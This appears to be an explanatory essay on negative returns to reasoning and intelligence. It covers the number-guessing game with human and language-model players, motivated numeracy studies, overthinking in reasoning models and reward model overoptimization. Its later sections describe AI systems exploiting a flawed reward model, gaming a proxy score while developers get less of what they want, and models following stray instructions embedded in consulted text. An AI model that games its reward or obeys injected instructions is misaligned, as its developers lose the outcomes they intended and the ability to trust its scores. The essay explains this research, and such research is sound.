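The argument for zero is valid if everyone follows it to the end, but most people don't. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from Spektrum readers who had worked out that the reasoning leads to zero. Of these readers, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers because they realised that many people would stop earlier, but most of them underestimated how much earlier and stayed below 10. The average choice of the 50 readers was 6, less than half the target.

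The entrants who collected data did better. Before entering the Spektrum contest, 21 people tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. The winning numbers of all three 1997 contests were in that range. One of the 21 had recruited 150 players on the internet. The winning number in his trial was 14.81, and he submitted 14.2, close to the winner's 14.7. One of the winners of the chess contest had also asked several groups first, including mathematics classes.

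Skill at chess hardly helped. The 28 grandmasters chose 33.0 on average, and all the entrants together chose 32.2.

The best answer is two thirds of the average you expect. Suppose a player expects 40 per cent of the others to choose at random, 30 per cent to choose 33.3, 20 per cent to choose 22.2 and 10 per cent to choose zero. The expected average is 34.4, so the best answer is 23. A far more intelligent player with the same expectations would also choose 23, and could do better only by predicting the others' choices more accurately.

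Language models take their opponents into account. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the game. For 21 of them, the typical guess was 20 when Kim said the opponents were people and zero when he said they were other AI models. But models often overestimate how far people will reason. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) reports that most models choose lower numbers than people do. According to PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, people in an earlier experiment averaged 36.7, which makes the target 24.5, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2.

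More advanced models don't always do better at guessing games. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models in such games against the recorded choices of real groups. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, won 17 per cent of its games, while the newer reasoning model GPT-5.4 won 8 per cent. Yet GPT-5.4 got 96 per cent of the answers right in an economics contest for students, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5 also did very well in the economics contest but won 16 per cent of its guessing games, so being good at economics questions doesn't necessarily make a model worse at the games.

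In the two-player version, choosing zero is not a mistake, because the lower number always wins and so zero cannot lose. *Strategizing with AI* found that the models failed to choose it.

Reasoning too deeply can also remove the advantage of reasoning without doing harm. In the game Colonel Blotto, players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments of this game in which people beat language models. Players who reasoned to the right depth did well, but those who went deeper had no clear advantage over those who used the simplest strategies.

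### Numeracy and political disagreement

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to use numbers, and then a problem about a made-up experiment. The experiment tested a skin cream for some people and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others. The numbers were the same, but the researchers swapped the column labels for half of each group, so that the cream or ban worked in one version and backfired in the other.

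Suppose that among people who used the cream, 225 got better and 75 got worse, and among people who didn't, 105 got better and 20 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because only 75 per cent of users got better, compared with 84 per cent of non-users. Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which two shortcuts gave the wrong answer: comparing how many users got better with how many got worse, and comparing how many users got better with how many non-users did.

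More numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, answers were less accurate and depended on people's politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was larger among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people accept the obvious answer when it suits their politics, and use their skill to find the mistake only when it doesn't.

The gap can grow even when everyone is more accurate. Suppose that people with low numeracy are right 40 per cent of the time when the correct answer suits them and 30 per cent when it doesn't, while people with high numeracy are right 75 and 40 per cent of the time. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, although the more numerate group is more accurate in both cases. The returns to numeracy would then be negative for political agreement but positive for accuracy.

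Even the larger gap among more numerate people is in doubt. A later study with a large online sample got results similar to the original ones. But Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people's politics affected their answers but did not find a stronger effect among the more numerate. Kahan objected, in emails published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their sample differed from his in size and in its spread of numeracy and political views. His objection is reasonable, because a small study can easily miss a difference in the size of an effect between two groups.

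It applies much less to *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large sample chosen to represent the American population and found no link between the two. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on the subject, notes that this study took the earlier concerns into account. The evidence now leans against the effect.

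If the effect exists in some settings, it may come from people's different starting beliefs about the facts rather than from political loyalty. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that handgun bans reduce crime and another thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Both then see a study whose result is three times as likely if bans work as if they don't. If both reason perfectly, the first will now be 92 per cent confident that bans work and the second 43 per cent, so they will still disagree.

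Kahan asked what the table showed, not whether bans work, so strictly these prior beliefs should not have affected the answer. But it is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, just as people weigh themselves again if they seem to have lost ten kilograms overnight. Only numerate people would gain much from checking the table, so the gap would be larger among them even if nobody cared about politics. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure people's earlier beliefs about guns as well as their party.

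Kahan attributes the problem to people's goals. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, but a voter can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. Numerate people who argue themselves into their group's view may be serving their own interests well, but they make it harder for the country as a whole to agree on the facts.

### Language models that reason for too long

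Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the model has to say how many fruits you have, and the correct answer is always two. The model first reads that you have an apple and an orange, then reads one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code before it reaches the question.

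When the irrelevant material was about probabilities, the models were almost always right with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent when there were five irrelevant statements. OpenAI's o3 was less affected, and when the irrelevant material was code, its accuracy improved when it was asked to reason more.

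The fall for DeepSeek R1 is the largest but also the weakest evidence. It appeared only when the model chose how long to reason and Gema and colleagues sorted five of its answers to each question by length. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the errors. When they set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1 did not show this fall, but Claude Opus 4 still did.

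Familiar wording caused a similar problem. The researchers wrote easy questions that resembled well-known puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements tended to make the models more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

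Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict much less. This shift mostly disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their real grades.

A simple calculation shows how further reasoning can help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones. Suppose that each further round of reasoning corrects 30 per cent of a model's wrong answers but spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. Accuracy then moves towards 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86 per cent, wherever it starts. On questions that the model initially gets right half the time, accuracy rises to 63 per cent after one round and 71 per cent after two. On questions that it initially gets right 99 per cent of the time, accuracy falls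 to 94 per cent after one round and keeps falling.

Studies from 2026 still find the effect, at least in some models. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how answers changed during reasoning and found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguished wasted reasoning from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and found both in reasoning models. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), when no irrelevant material was added, longer reasoning helped on two tests and hurt on two others. When misleading material was added, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model. This study also sorted answers by length, so it has the same weakness as the result for DeepSeek R1.

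Reasoning may be less likely to harm larger models' results. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models could ignore stray instructions inside a text they were only meant to consult. Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters did worse at this when they reasoned first, but some larger ones did better. Without reasoning, however, the larger Qwen3 models did worse than the smaller ones, perhaps because they had a stronger tendency to follow any instruction they saw. Greater general ability went with a worse result here, but the likely cause is what developers had trained the models to do.

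Nobody seems to have repeated the fruit test on the strongest models of late 2026. On the easy puzzles of Humanity's First Exam, such models did either better with more reasoning or about the same.

Most of these experiments kept the model the same and changed only the length of its reasoning. They therefore measure the returns to more effort with a fixed method, and give little evidence about what a more intelligent model would do in the same time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computing works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. Otherwise it may only produce more mistakes.

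### Aiming at a stand-in for the real goal

A language model writes millions of answers in training, too many for people to judge each one, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers and train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

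Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 250 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model trained on their choices might score longer answers higher, even beyond 250 words. Training a language model to raise this score would improve its answers at first, as they grew from 100 words to 250. But the score would keep rising as the answers grew to 2,000 words, even though readers would lose patience well before that length.

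Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid asking people to judge every answer, they used one fixed reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges, and trained other reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model for an imitation's score. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the imitation's score kept rising.

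For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score roughly follows

R = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point (the square root of a standard statistical distance), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone when d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. After that, the model is worse than before training began. The imitation's own score fits the same kind of curve with a much smaller β, so it peaks far later. With an α of 1, and a β of 0.5 for the true result and 0.1 for the measured score, the numbers look like this.

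| Distance from the starting point (d) | Measured score | True result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 7.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | −1.5 |

A better reward model moves the peak further out. If β for the true result were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak would come at a distance of 4.5, and the best result would be 1.8 instead of 1.4.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with these methods, and the same formula fitted well (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse, so length was not the only weakness that training exploited. In September 2026, researchers were still working towards an accurate rule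 for how far developers can safely push training with a given amount of preference data (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026).

Greater intelligence makes this problem worse only because the target is wrong. A more able system finds high-scoring answers faster, including those that score well for bad reasons, so it may sooner reach the point where results get worse as the score rises. Its returns measured by the score are still positive, so if the system really aims at the score, it is achieving more of its own goal while its developers get less of what they want.

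### Choosing to think less

An agent that does worse when it reasons further could apparently just stop earlier. For example, a player who can reason to zero in the guessing game can still choose 15. If stopping earlier always worked, intelligence could have negative returns only through drawbacks that remain however little the agent thinks, such as the energy an animal's large brain uses.

The reply can fail when other people know how able the agent is. Suppose a chess hustler plays strangers for €10 a game and wins 60 per cent of the time, with no draws, making an average of €2 a game. If the hustler improves and wins 95 per cent of games, the average rises to €9, but only until people find out and refuse to play. Playing badly for a while won't bring opponents back if they know the hustler can play well again at any time. Other people's reactions may also explain why coworkers rate very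 intelligent managers lower.

People react to a reputation for intelligence, even an undeserved one. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played the guessing game against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. They chose lower numbers than against other people, and chose zero more often, because they expected the models to reason well. But both models, which were early versions, had picked 50.

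An agent that reasons more can also do worse because others know it is free to reconsider. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $100 and the other can accept or refuse, but a refusal leaves both with nothing. Someone known to refuse any offer below $40 out of pride will probably get $40. An agent that cares only about money, and is known to think every decision through, may be offered $1, because the other player expects it to prefer $1 to nothing. Deciding in advance not to think about the offer would help only if the agent couldn't change its mind and the other player knew that. A more able agent may be better at making such a commitment, for example by signing a contract or leaving the decision to a simple program that both players can inspect.

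The most serious difficulty is that an agent may not know when to stop reasoning. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy often fell as reasoning got longer, even when the models decided for themselves how long to reason. To stop at the right time, a model has to recognise that the question is easy or that its latest idea is worse than its first, and it can get either judgement wrong. Examples with known answers helped in the task about grades because they gave the model something to check its ideas against.

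When a system is trained with a faulty reward model, its score is still rising when the true result begins to fall, so the score alone can't show when to stop. Developers can stop the training at the right time only if they check some of the answers by another method. They could regularly ask people to rate a fresh sample and stop when the ratings fall. This works as long as people can still tell which answers are better.
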